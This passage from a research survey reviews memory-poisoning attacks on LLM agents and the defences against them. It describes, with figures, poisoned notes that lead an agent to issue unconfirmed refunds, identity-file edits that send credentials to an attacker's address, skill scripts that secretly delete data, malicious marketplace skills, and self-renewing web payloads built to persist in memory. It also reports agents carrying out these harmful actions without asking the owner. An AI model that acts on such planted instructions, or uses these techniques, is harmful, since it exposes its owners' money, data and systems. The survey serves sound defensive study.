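Without a defence, the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended answer in an average of 62.6% of cases across ten models. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 66.9%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 54.7%, so using a newer model did not prevent the attack. Text from tools and other agents was more harmful than text from users. Memory systems that stored whole passages were the most vulnerable, while splitting passages into separate facts weakened some payloads.

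### Recommendation poisoning on real websites

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a simple form of memory poisoning for marketing. Their web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor therefore sends the instruction as part of an ordinary query, without having read the whole prompt.

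Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Free software for adding such buttons to a website makes the technique easy to copy.

Microsoft counted attempts but not how many memories they changed or how many recommendations became biased. The report's example of an assistant saving a website as a trusted source uses a fictional site, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also fictional. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

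This is good evidence that businesses want to influence what assistants remember, but weak evidence that they have succeeded. The count is also a poor measure of how common the buttons are, since Microsoft looked at links in email and many buttons may never appear there.

### Separate memories and genuine records

MINJA depends on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate one, the attacker's questions would affect only the attacker's own memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack another user's account, but someone who can do that probably has easier ways to cause harm. Separate memories therefore look like a strong defence against MINJA, though they prevent users from benefiting from each other's experience. They don't stop poisoned emails, or buttons that make the memory's owner send the attacker's request.

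It is less clear how well genuine records protect an agent. Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 while keeping the attack the same. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the patient test, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% in the medication test and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping test.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects from the same attack on a medical agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding six genuine records cut this to about 6% and 0%. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, success rose again to 38% and 27%, because false records could rank lower and still be retrieved.

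Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap. Sunil and colleagues sent only two attack queries before testing the victim's question, and two of their six genuine records concerned the same patient. Dong and colleagues used up to 15 attack queries, and each could leave several false records as the note got shorter. Their ordinary requests never mentioned the victim.

A genuine record protects the agent only if it is close enough to the request to take a false record's place. Records about other patients usually aren't close enough, but in the patient test they can be, because its questions are short and worded much the same for every patient.

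Sunil and colleagues expect that the millions of records in a real hospital system would make the attack very difficult. The number of records about the same patient probably matters more than the total. MemMorph's three planted records still succeeded 43.1% of the time after the store had grown to 2,000 genuine ones. For the same reason, false records about a new supplier with no history would probably succeed more often than false records about one the firm pays every week. The 6% figure comes from one pair of patients and an agent that ranked records by how many characters differed, not by embeddings, so it isn't a general estimate.

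### Source labels, audits and expiry

Gao and colleagues tested defences on the same cases. The middle columns show how often the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | One false record | Several harmless-looking records | Dormant record | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Favour records from reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
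| Check consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Have an LLM judge each record before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Dash and colleagues recommend provenance labels, which record where each memory came from so that the program can rank memories from doubtful sources lower or quarantine them. The most similar defence in the table is favouring reliable sources. It worked well against attacks that needed several records, probably because it kept at least one of those records out of the context, but it barely affected other attacks. Labels also help little when the source is legitimate. For example, MINJA's attacker is a genuine user, and the request from a "Summarize with AI" button comes from the memory's owner.

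Checking records before saving them did much better and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the attacks were fixed in advance, not adapted to the checks. MemMorph's records, which imitate normal notes, were harder to catch. An LLM that audited the memory reduced their success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%.

False alarms can also be a much bigger problem than they appear to be in the table. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's queries. With instructions written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 in the patient test but none in the shopping or multiple-choice tests. With general instructions, it caught 123 in the patient test but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

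Expiry is the least tested of these defences. Sunil and colleagues gave each record a trust score that fell with age, so that the system would eventually stop retrieving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 records at full trust, and 54 of them were malicious. Neither run shows whether expiry works, because the initial scoring failed in both.

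Dong and colleagues point out that even with accurate scores, an attacker could plant a record just before the victim's request. Short expiry times would also delete useful records, while a malicious record that renews itself might never expire.

Sunil and colleagues suggest checking each claimed change to facts such as patient numbers against a database that users can't alter. The office assistant could likewise check account numbers against the firm's protected supplier list before every payment, which would make a false account number in its notes harmless. But it couldn't use such a list to check which invoicing software the manager prefers or which websites she trusts.

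## Poisoned memory, identity and skill files in a live agent

Besides its memory files, the personal assistant OpenClaw keeps files between sessions that describe its owner, set its rules and extend what it can do, and it can edit them itself. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) poisoned each kind of file in turn. They used a live agent connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini, whereas most earlier tests ran in simulations.

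### Capability, identity and knowledge

Wang and colleagues divide OpenClaw's persistent state according to what it does for the agent.

| Part | Files | Contents | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The skills folder, with a SKILL.md file for each skill and often shell or Python scripts | What the agent can do | Code that runs on the owner's machine |
| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | The agent's persona and values, the owner's profile, operating rules | A contact or web address that the agent treats as approved by the owner |
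| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | Facts, preferences and habits | A false history that makes a harmful request look routine |

Some entries fit more than one category. The office assistant could save Northfield's account number as a fact in MEMORY.md or as part of a trusted contact in USER.md. The choice matters because a false preference is harder to check than a false fact.

OpenClaw loads the identity and memory files into the context window at the start of each session. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZoneClaw* that this gives the owner's instructions and a claim copied from a stranger's email the same standing. Dash and colleagues, however, found that OpenClaw searched its memory only when the model called a search tool, so the two studies may have used different versions or looked at different memory files.

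Ma and colleagues tested how much one stored line influences an agent by adding a plausible writing convention to its memory, which said that documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions. They then gave the agent 30 office tasks that didn't ask for such a review. The agent added the review in 14 of them. It never added the review when the user's request overrode the convention, and it added the review in four tasks when another line in memory advised against unrequested additions. An owner can therefore counteract a bad note, but only by anticipating what it will say.

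### A change in one session, harm in another

The attacks in Wang and colleagues' study have two phases. In the injection phase, the attacker gets a change into the agent's files. In the trigger phase, normally in a new session, an ordinary-looking request makes the agent act on the change. The refund attack works like this:

1. A message asks the agent to note in MEMORY.md that the owner regularly refunds recent charges to avoid payment disputes. The agent saves the note.
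2. In a new session, a message asks the agent to handle the usual refunds.
3. The agent reads the note, treats the refunds as routine and issues them without asking.

In a demonstration on Wang and colleagues' project page, an agent given a false note made six refunds worth $867.97. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved. Without the note, the agent treated batch refunds as a significant decision and asked for confirmation.

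In the identity example, the attacker adds a web address to USER.md as the owner's backup location. On a later request to back up its settings, the agent uploads the owner's credentials to that address. The agent still recognises that credentials are sensitive, but it treats the address as authorised.

The capability example is a skill that looks up the computer's public IP address. Its description is harmless and the lookup works, but the script also deletes the agent's workspace in the background, including its memory and other skills.

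### Twelve scenarios on four models

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios. Half leak private data: login credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails and medical notes. The others cause damage that is hard to undo, such as cancelling customers' subscriptions, emailing a false contract termination or permanently deleting the owner's mail.

Each model was tested on 88 cases. Twelve had no poisoning, as a baseline, while 24 poisoned the agent's knowledge, 26 its identity and 26 its capabilities. The researchers ran every case five times, for a total of 440 runs per model. They sent the prompts through Telegram and verified the results outside the agent, for example by looking for the email at its destination or checking Stripe for a refund. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

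| What was poisoned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Capability | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |
| Identity | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design, not in any particular model. Every kind of poisoning made every model less safe, which partly supports this conclusion. But the model still matters a great deal, since poisoned identity files worked more than twice as often on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.6.

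Attempts to save a false fact to MEMORY.md succeeded at least 98% of the time on three models and 75% of the time on Opus. Identity files were somewhat harder to change, with success rates from 65.4% on Opus to 96.2% on GPT-5.4.

To measure the trigger phase separately, the researchers also put the poisoned text directly into the memory and identity files. The next table shows how often each model then took the harmful action.

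| Location of the poison | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | 98.3% | 100% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Earlier in the same conversation | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| Identity files | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| A skill's written instructions | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| A skill's script | 100% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100% |

Opus acted on false facts twice as often when they were in MEMORY.md as when they came up in conversation. Storing a claim seems to give it extra weight, at least with this model. The knowledge scores in the earlier table include the conversation tests, although nothing from them persists after the session, so poisoned memory files alone are probably more dangerous than the 74.4% average suggests.

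### Code the model doesn't read

A skill's written instructions enter the context window, where the model can reject them, but its scripts can run without their code ever entering the context. The model chooses an action such as "look up the IP address", the program runs the script, and the model reads the result. The model may therefore see only a harmless request and a correct answer.

Opus almost never followed malicious instructions in a skill's text, but it ran every malicious script. Its capability score of 55.4% falls between these extremes because 14 of the 26 capability cases used scripts. If all the cases had used scripts, Opus would have looked as vulnerable as Sonnet.

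GPT-5.4 did better because it sometimes opened a script and refused to run it. Developers could require the model to read every script before running it, but a script can also download code or instructions that weren't there when the model read it. Wang and colleagues recommend protections outside the model, including isolation, human approval before a script runs, and code signing, which verifies who published a script and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Isolation would have limited the damage from the IP lookup skill, whose task didn't require deleting files.

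### Defences written into the agent's files

The researchers tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5. Each adds text to a different part of the agent's state:

- The knowledge defence adds facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible.
- The identity defence adds rules to AGENTS.md, including one to confirm before acting on outside services.
- The capability defence is a skill called GuardianClaw. Before a consequential action, the agent checks whether the owner clearly asked for it, whether it is reversible, how many items it affects, whether mild wording hides the risk, and whether the instruction makes sense coming from its source.

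| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge attacks | Identity attacks | Capability attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Knowledge | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Identity | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

GuardianClaw protected memory and identity files better than the defences designed specifically for them, probably because it makes the agent examine the action it is about to take. Adding safety facts or rules only gives the model more text to weigh against the poisoned content.

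The checklist doesn't help with a script the model never opens, which probably explains most of the remaining 63.8% attack success rate. If every malicious script still worked and every text attack failed, the rate would be 53.8%.

GuardianClaw also has to be in the agent's context to work. When the researchers installed it but didn't load it at the start of the session, the agent didn't open it on its own, even before sensitive actions. In this setup, knowledge attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time and identity attacks 76.2%.

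Even the good results may not carry over to other attacks. The checklist warns about actions based on stored habits and about phrases such as "the usual", both of which the refund attack relies on. An attacker who had read the checklist could choose different wording.

### Protecting files from the agent that edits them

Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the poison from entering the files. Their "file protection" is a rule in AGENTS.md, not a technical lock. It requires the agent to show the user any change that could affect future sessions and to wait for approval before saving it. They tested it with the earlier attacks on memory and identity files, and with matching legitimate requests, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details.

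| Model | Hostile changes saved, before → after | Legitimate changes saved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

On average, protection cut the share of hostile changes the agent saved from 87.0% to 5.0%, and the share of legitimate ones from 100% to about 6%. The 97% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is the largest for a single model. On Sonnet, the protected agent saved a slightly larger share of hostile changes than of legitimate ones.

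The researchers call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn. They are right that the same files make the agent both useful and vulnerable. But the experiment is weaker evidence that models can't tell good changes from bad ones, because the rule required them to hold back both. The experiment also appears to count a proposal awaiting approval as a blocked update. If the owner would have approved the proposal with one word, the rule only slows the agent's learning.

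The results without protection are better evidence on this point. Three of the models saved about 90% or more of the hostile changes, and only Opus rejected a substantial share. Better judgement would help with obviously suspicious requests, but a false claim about a refund habit can be worded exactly like a true one. The model needs information about who made the claim and whether anything reliable supports it.

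OpenClaw has introduced Skill Workshop, which lets owners review proposed skills before they change how an agent works. This helps only if the owner reads the proposals, and an attacker who can send messages as the owner can approve their own proposals.

### Saving a claim without acting on it

Ma and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, lets the agent save outside claims but prevents it from acting on them without further evidence. ZoneClaw divides the agent's memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. Four processes share the work:

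1. The observer reads emails and web pages and saves their claims in the untrusted zone, along with their sources. It can't act on anything outside the agent.
2. The gatekeeper compares these claims with the policy and the trusted zone, and promotes those that pass.
3. The planner breaks the user's request into smaller tasks without seeing the untrusted zone.
4. The executor carries out the tasks, also without seeing the untrusted zone.

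Suppose an email announces a new account number for Northfield. The observer would save it, but the executor would keep using the number in the trusted zone unless the gatekeeper promoted the new one.

Ma and colleagues tested attackers who controlled only outside content: emails, chat messages, forum posts and marketplace listings. Some attacks made the agent send copies of later messages to the attacker, and others made it rely on a false source of information. Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent still completed 458 of 480 ordinary tasks.

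Existing defences were less consistent. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ClawGuard, which checks actions as the agent takes them, stopped all 30 attempts to copy emails to the attacker. But 29 of 30 attacks that redirected the agent to a false source on a developer forum still worked.

ZoneClaw protected the agent while still letting it learn. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts in 30 trials and none of the malicious instructions in another 30. The researchers also used their knowledge of the design to write attacks that faked evidence of approval or split the payload into harmless-looking pieces. None of these 30 attempts succeeded, but they covered only one scenario and one model.

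This is a promising but incomplete answer to the file-protection problem. A first-time supplier's real account number may have nothing in the trusted zone to support it, so the owner would still have to approve it. The prototype separates the processes by their contexts and tool permissions rather than by operating-system access controls. Its tests didn't cover malicious scripts.

### How much access the attacker needs

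Wang and colleagues' attacker already has considerable access to the agent. In the project page's refund example, the request to save a false note arrives as an ordinary user message. Someone who can send that message could also ask for the refunds directly. The baseline suggests that the agent would usually refuse a direct request or ask for confirmation, and poisoning is a way to avoid this.

Some of the triggers are also unlikely to come from an honest owner. A manager who never makes regular refunds has no reason to ask for "the usual ones", so the refund attack needs either a second message from the attacker or an owner who already makes similar refunds. The IP lookup is more realistic because anyone who installed the skill might use it.

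Ma and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can often succeed with less. On undefended OpenClaw with Sonnet 4.6, outside content alone led to a successful attack in 97 of 120 trials, although that content was designed to look worth saving.

Security researchers with experience attacking OpenClaw wrote all of the April study's attacks by hand. Wang and colleagues consider their results a likely lower bound, partly because they never combined poisoned files of different kinds. That seems fair for a skilled attacker with the same access, but the rates could be too high for a stranger who can only send email. The study tested only OpenClaw, so other agents may behave differently.

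Counting a request for confirmation as a successful defence understates the attack rates, because some owners would say yes. It also favours defences that make the agent ask more questions, and the defence results don't show how often GuardianClaw would interrupt ordinary work.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The capability tests assume that the owner installs the malicious skill, which ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, makes realistic. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that an owner can install a skill by asking for it in plain language. If the agent isn't sure which skill the owner means, it searches ClawHub and picks the top result.

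According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts and ratings to rank higher.

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. By 5 February, another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. High counts like these reflect how easily a few people could publish in bulk more than they reflect the number of attackers.

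*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified only 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. Different dates and definitions may explain the gap. According to the abstract, 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so it may describe a larger group. One of the 49 skills filled the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. Most of the others named in the abstract stole credentials or payment details, or ran hidden programs.

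Many ClawHavoc skills included instructions for the agent to install another program that the skill supposedly needed. The installation command downloaded malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. These attacks used written instructions to get the agent to run harmful code, combining two routes that Wang and colleagues tested separately.

### Scanning the marketplace

In February, OpenClaw began sending every published skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If VirusTotal hasn't already analysed an identical package, a Gemini model examines the whole package, including its scripts. VirusTotal (2026) says the aim is to describe what the skill does rather than what it claims to do. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw warned at the time that this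 was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain language doesn't match any virus signature.

Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked:

- Two claimed to help users of the trading site TradingView but installed password-stealing software. They used the same kind of false installation step as ClawHavoc.
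- Another hid the command that installed its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog had exposed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
- A financial adviser skill fetched a product list from its publisher's website each time it ran and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission.
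- The fifth got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from the launch of a new token.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The skills show that known techniques still got past the scanners. Five examples don't show how common malicious skills are on the marketplace, which had more than 56,000 skills by July, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

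In June, OpenClaw added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that looks for hidden instructions and other agent-specific risks. Each skill now also has a Skill Card describing what it does and where it came from. ClawHub checks these cards instead of relying on the publisher's description, according to Mitchell (2026) in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*.

OpenClaw's announcement describes ordinary malware scanning as a relatively solved problem and risks specific to agents as unsolved. The padded file and the two password stealers make the first claim look optimistic. When Unit 42 compared skills' descriptions with their behaviour across a whole registry, most didn't match, usually because of careless documentation. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of malice, and blocking every mismatched skill would remove many harmless ones.

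Scanning a package also can't reveal everything it will do later. The publisher of the financial adviser skill could change its recommendations at any time by editing the list on the website, without touching the files on ClawHub. Unit 42 recommends monitoring the websites that installed skills connect to and comparing them with the skills' documentation, which could expose this kind of change after a clean scan.

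## Web instructions that survive memory updates

The attacks on OpenClaw's files mostly began with a message asking the agent to save a note, or with an owner installing a skill. A web page can also get text into an agent's memory, but the text often does little harm because newer material pushes it out or the agent never looks it up again. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed a page whose instructions stay in use. The name comes from botnets, in which a "zombie" computer works normally for its owner while also running someone else's commands.

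### How a session becomes memory

Yang and colleagues model the agent as a fixed LLM with a memory that changes between sessions:

    Mⱼ₊₁ = F(Mⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the memory at the start of session j, Cⱼ is everything that happens in that session, and F is the procedure that combines them. F might copy the session word for word, summarise it or extract lessons from it. The attacker can't see or edit the memory, or change F, the model or the user's requests. But anyone can publish a web page, and if the agent reads it during session j, the page becomes part of Cⱼ.

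In the office assistant, the attack might go like this:

1. The manager asks for the cheapest printer paper. One of the shops the assistant visits belongs to the attacker, and its page contains hidden instructions.
2. The assistant compares the prices correctly and reports back.
3. F adds a record of the session to the memory, including the instructions.
4. A week later, the manager asks for a summary of unpaid invoices. The program loads the record, and the model treats the instructions as part of its routine. It writes the summary and also sends the conversation to the attacker.

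Yang and colleagues call the first three steps the infection phase and the last step the trigger phase. The agent can leak data without an email tool by putting the data in a web address on the attacker's server and opening it.

### Sliding windows

A sliding-window memory keeps the most recent text, up to a limit of L tokens:

    Mⱼ₊₁ = last L tokens of (Mⱼ + Cⱼ)

If the window holds 20,000 tokens and each task adds 2,000, an ordinary injection disappears after about ten tasks. To last longer, the payload has to make the agent load it again. Yang and colleagues' payload does this by making the agent reopen the attacker's page as it works, and each visit adds a new copy at the newest end of the window.

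This makes the attack depend on the page. If the agent's owner blocks the address, the agent can't fetch new copies of the instructions, and the last copy eventually drops out of its memory. Repeated visits to the same unfamiliar site should also stand out in the agent's logs. However, editing the page would let the attacker change the instructions of every agent that returns to it.

### Retrieval stores

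A retrieval store, written D, loads only the records most similar to the current request but never drops any:

    Dⱼ₊₁ = Dⱼ + records made from Cⱼ

The payload no longer needs renewal, but the program still has to load it from memory. The similarity measure that MINJA exploits would rank a note about printer paper low for a request about invoices. MINJA's attacker can aim at one expected question, but a zombie payload is meant to appear whatever the user asks.

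Yang and colleagues therefore surround copies of the instructions with varied sentences on common subjects, so that at least one copy is likely to resemble almost any request. They call this semantic aliasing. They express the goal as a retrieval probability that approaches 1 for every request, but they do not prove that the method achieves it.

### What the experiments found

The tests used Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash in an agent that could search the web, open pages and run commands. The agent first did baited tasks that led it to the malicious page, three with the sliding window and 300 with the retrieval store, which held 3,000 entries. It then did 20 rounds of unrelated, harmless web tasks, such as looking up a price. The attack success rate is the share of those rounds in which the agent carried out the malicious command, averaged over three runs.

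For comparison, the researchers used four injections without a persistence mechanism. These disappeared from the sliding window once newer text filled it, while the self-renewing payload was present in 100% of rounds. That figure does not measure whether the model obeyed the payload.

The retrieval store collected about 240 copies of the zombie payload, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent loaded 50 records for an unrelated request, about 23 were malicious.

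Yang and colleagues also tried three defences that change the prompt. One repeats the user's task after the outside text, another warns the model about malicious instructions, and the third marks where outside text begins and ends. Attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each defence.

### Three hundred baited tasks

According to the paper's abstract, memory can turn a one-time injection into a lasting compromise. The retrieval experiment doesn't test this, because it sent the agent to the malicious page in 300 separate tasks. Few users would do that by accident, but repeated exposure is more plausible if an agent checks the same site every day or an attacker controls many pages on one subject. The paper's two case studies, a medical assistant and a shopping agent, start from a single exposure, but the paper gives no success rates for them.

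The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a single exposure. The 240 copies make up about 8% of a 3,000-entry store, so 50 records chosen at random would include about four of them. The agent loaded 23, which suggests that the copies' wording mattered as well as their number. But each copy was loaded only about one time in ten. An agent with a single copy might therefore load it for roughly 10% of unrelated requests, and for fewer if it loads fewer than 50 records. That effect is much weaker than the main result, but still dangerous for an agent in daily use.

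*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a single exposure. It tested a simulated email assistant that received one malicious email. The payload stayed dormant until the user raised a sensitive topic, such as tax or health, and then made the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. The table gives success rates after 100 harmless sessions.

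| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% |
| Retrieval of past text | 85% | 80% |
| Facts extracted by an LLM (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| List of saved notes | 85% | 15% |

The sliding-window payload did not have to renew itself here, possibly because a modern context window can hold many short sessions. The attack was also easier in one respect, since the payload had to match only requests about one topic instead of all requests. The attacker could test each email on a copy of the assistant and improve it over up to 40 rounds. Results varied widely when the researchers reordered the harmless sessions, so small differences between the designs mean little.

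### Does summarising protect the agent?

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of the memory-update function F. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history. The rate fell to about 12% with verbal reflection, in which the agent writes comments on what happened, and to between 3% and 15% with refined experience, in which it extracts lessons for later use. Summarising therefore cut the success rate by at least four-fifths, but the researchers say this is not a valid defence.

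Their reason is that a summary can still turn a malicious command into a permanent rule. The 15% figure is for running commands, the most dangerous of the actions they tested. If rounds were independent, an agent with a 15% risk per round would have a 96% chance of running the command at least once in 20 rounds. Even at 3%, the chance would be 46%. But as with repeated injections, the rounds probably weren't independent. We also can't tell from an average over three runs whether one agent was badly infected or all three were slightly infected.

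A stronger reason is that the payload wasn't adapted to summarising. Yang and colleagues suggest that summarising sometimes discards wordy injections as noise, so a short payload that reads like a fact might survive more often. The Mem0 results support this. Mem0 reduces each exchange to separate facts, but attacks tuned against it worked about as often as attacks on stored raw text. MemMorph's records also stayed effective after memory software rewrote them.

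Summaries can even strengthen a false claim. Dash and colleagues note that the instructions for condensing a session usually don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that real memory products rewrite tentative remarks as settled facts, which agents then act on because they sound certain. For example, an email saying that Northfield may be changing banks could become a note that Northfield has changed banks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a poisoned record may be prioritized in retrieval once the agent condenses it into a general lesson.

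Yang and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should rely on summarising to stop an attacker who expects it. But calling it "not a valid defense" understates its value, because it greatly reduces attacks that weren't written to survive it, and those are probably most of the attacks on the web today. Where an agent doesn't need its raw history, storing a summary is the safer choice.

### Stored but not yet acted on

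The comparison also leaves open why success fell. An attack through memory has to pass three stages:

    P(success) = P(stored) × P(loaded, if stored) × P(obeyed, if loaded)

For the three versions of F, Yang and colleagues report only how often the agent acted, which doesn't show whether the payload was in its memory. The summaries may have left the payload out, in which case the agent is clean. But if the payload is in memory and the model ignored it for 20 rounds, a different task could still trigger it.

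In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) scored 29 hosted models separately on whether they stored a malicious instruction and whether they acted on it. The agent's document collection contained a fake compliance rule to send copies of outgoing email to an outside "audit" address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules and save them. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent in the fourth to draft a project email.

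Seven models sent mail to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven others did so less often. Three models usually stored the attacker's address but never used it in 40 runs each. This doesn't show that they were safe, since they sent almost no email at all because the user had asked only for a draft. Leong then supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email.

| Model | Stored the attacker's address | Sent mail to the attacker when asked for a draft | Sent mail to the attacker when asked to send |
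|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The first column comes from the draft test. The second test changed both the content and the request, so it can't show which change mattered more, but it does show that the zeros aren't evidence of resistance.

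The agents' behavior also varied with what they had stored in memory. In the second test, Sol and Haiku sent mail to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs in which they had stored a plain instruction, and in none of the other 23, in which they had stored a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing about the address. This suggests that a summary that preserves doubt could protect an agent, but it is only an association, and *Manufactured Confidence* reports that adding notes about uncertainty did not prevent harmful decisions.

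Whether an agent acts on a stored rule depends on the later task as well as the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models in the zombie experiments, stored Leong's rule in all ten runs and acted on it in one. It followed stored rules far more often in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where the later task often needs a detail that the false rule supplies, such as the payee in an expense summary. Once it had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule 76% of the time in OpenClaw and 59% in Claude Code. An agent may follow a rule more readily when it fills a gap in the user's task than when it calls for an extra email.

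*MemHarmBench* also measured how long stored rules last without renewal, and their effect declined slowly. Among Claude Code agents that had stored a rule, the share that followed it fell after four unrelated sessions from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

Some models block the attack earlier. In Leong's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 never saved the rule, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 kept at most a security warning about it. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise stored only 15 of 200 false memories about agent actions, while GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of false memories. Across models, agents acted on 60% to 89% of the false memories they retrieved, but those rates exclude attacks that failed at an earlier stage.

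Leong is the paper's only author, and nobody has independently replicated the results. The software used for an earlier version of the paper had a bug that discarded the attacker's rule as the agent saved it. GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs with the bug, but sent data in all ten runs without it. If a test doesn't check whether the rule is still in memory, a model can appear safe only because the rule was lost.

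### Finding and deleting the payload

Owners often learn of an infection only after the agent has done something wrong. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from the harmful request and replay it, leaving out one retrieved record each time:

    influence of a record = harm with it − harm without it

The defense combines this with a search for records that contradict similar ones, then deletes the most suspicious records. In tests on GPT-4o against MINJA's false records, it cut attack success from 70% to 0% on question answering and from 83.3% to 0% on shopping. Deleting the same number of records at random didn't help.

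A zombie payload would be harder to find this way, because if 23 of the loaded records carry the same instructions, removing one changes almost nothing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their influence score may work less well when several records act together. Their method succeeded with 15% to 20% of the store poisoned, a higher share than in the zombie experiment, so having many copies doesn't necessarily defeat it. But they didn't test a payload that renews itself.

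*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes another defence, A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that each retrieved record leads to and discards the outliers. When nearly half the records are malicious, the genuine ones could become the outliers.

Deleting records also leaves their source in place. Leong stopped the attack on eight of nine open models by removing the tool that reads stored memories. But in further tests, three other models found the attacker's document again and followed it directly in 13 to 39 of 40 runs. The owner of a zombie agent would similarly have to clean the memory and block the attacker's page. The agent can't be trusted to do the cleaning either. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that some models refused a malicious instruction but left it in memory, and that agents sometimes moved risky instructions to a more trusted file.

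### Keeping outside text out of memory

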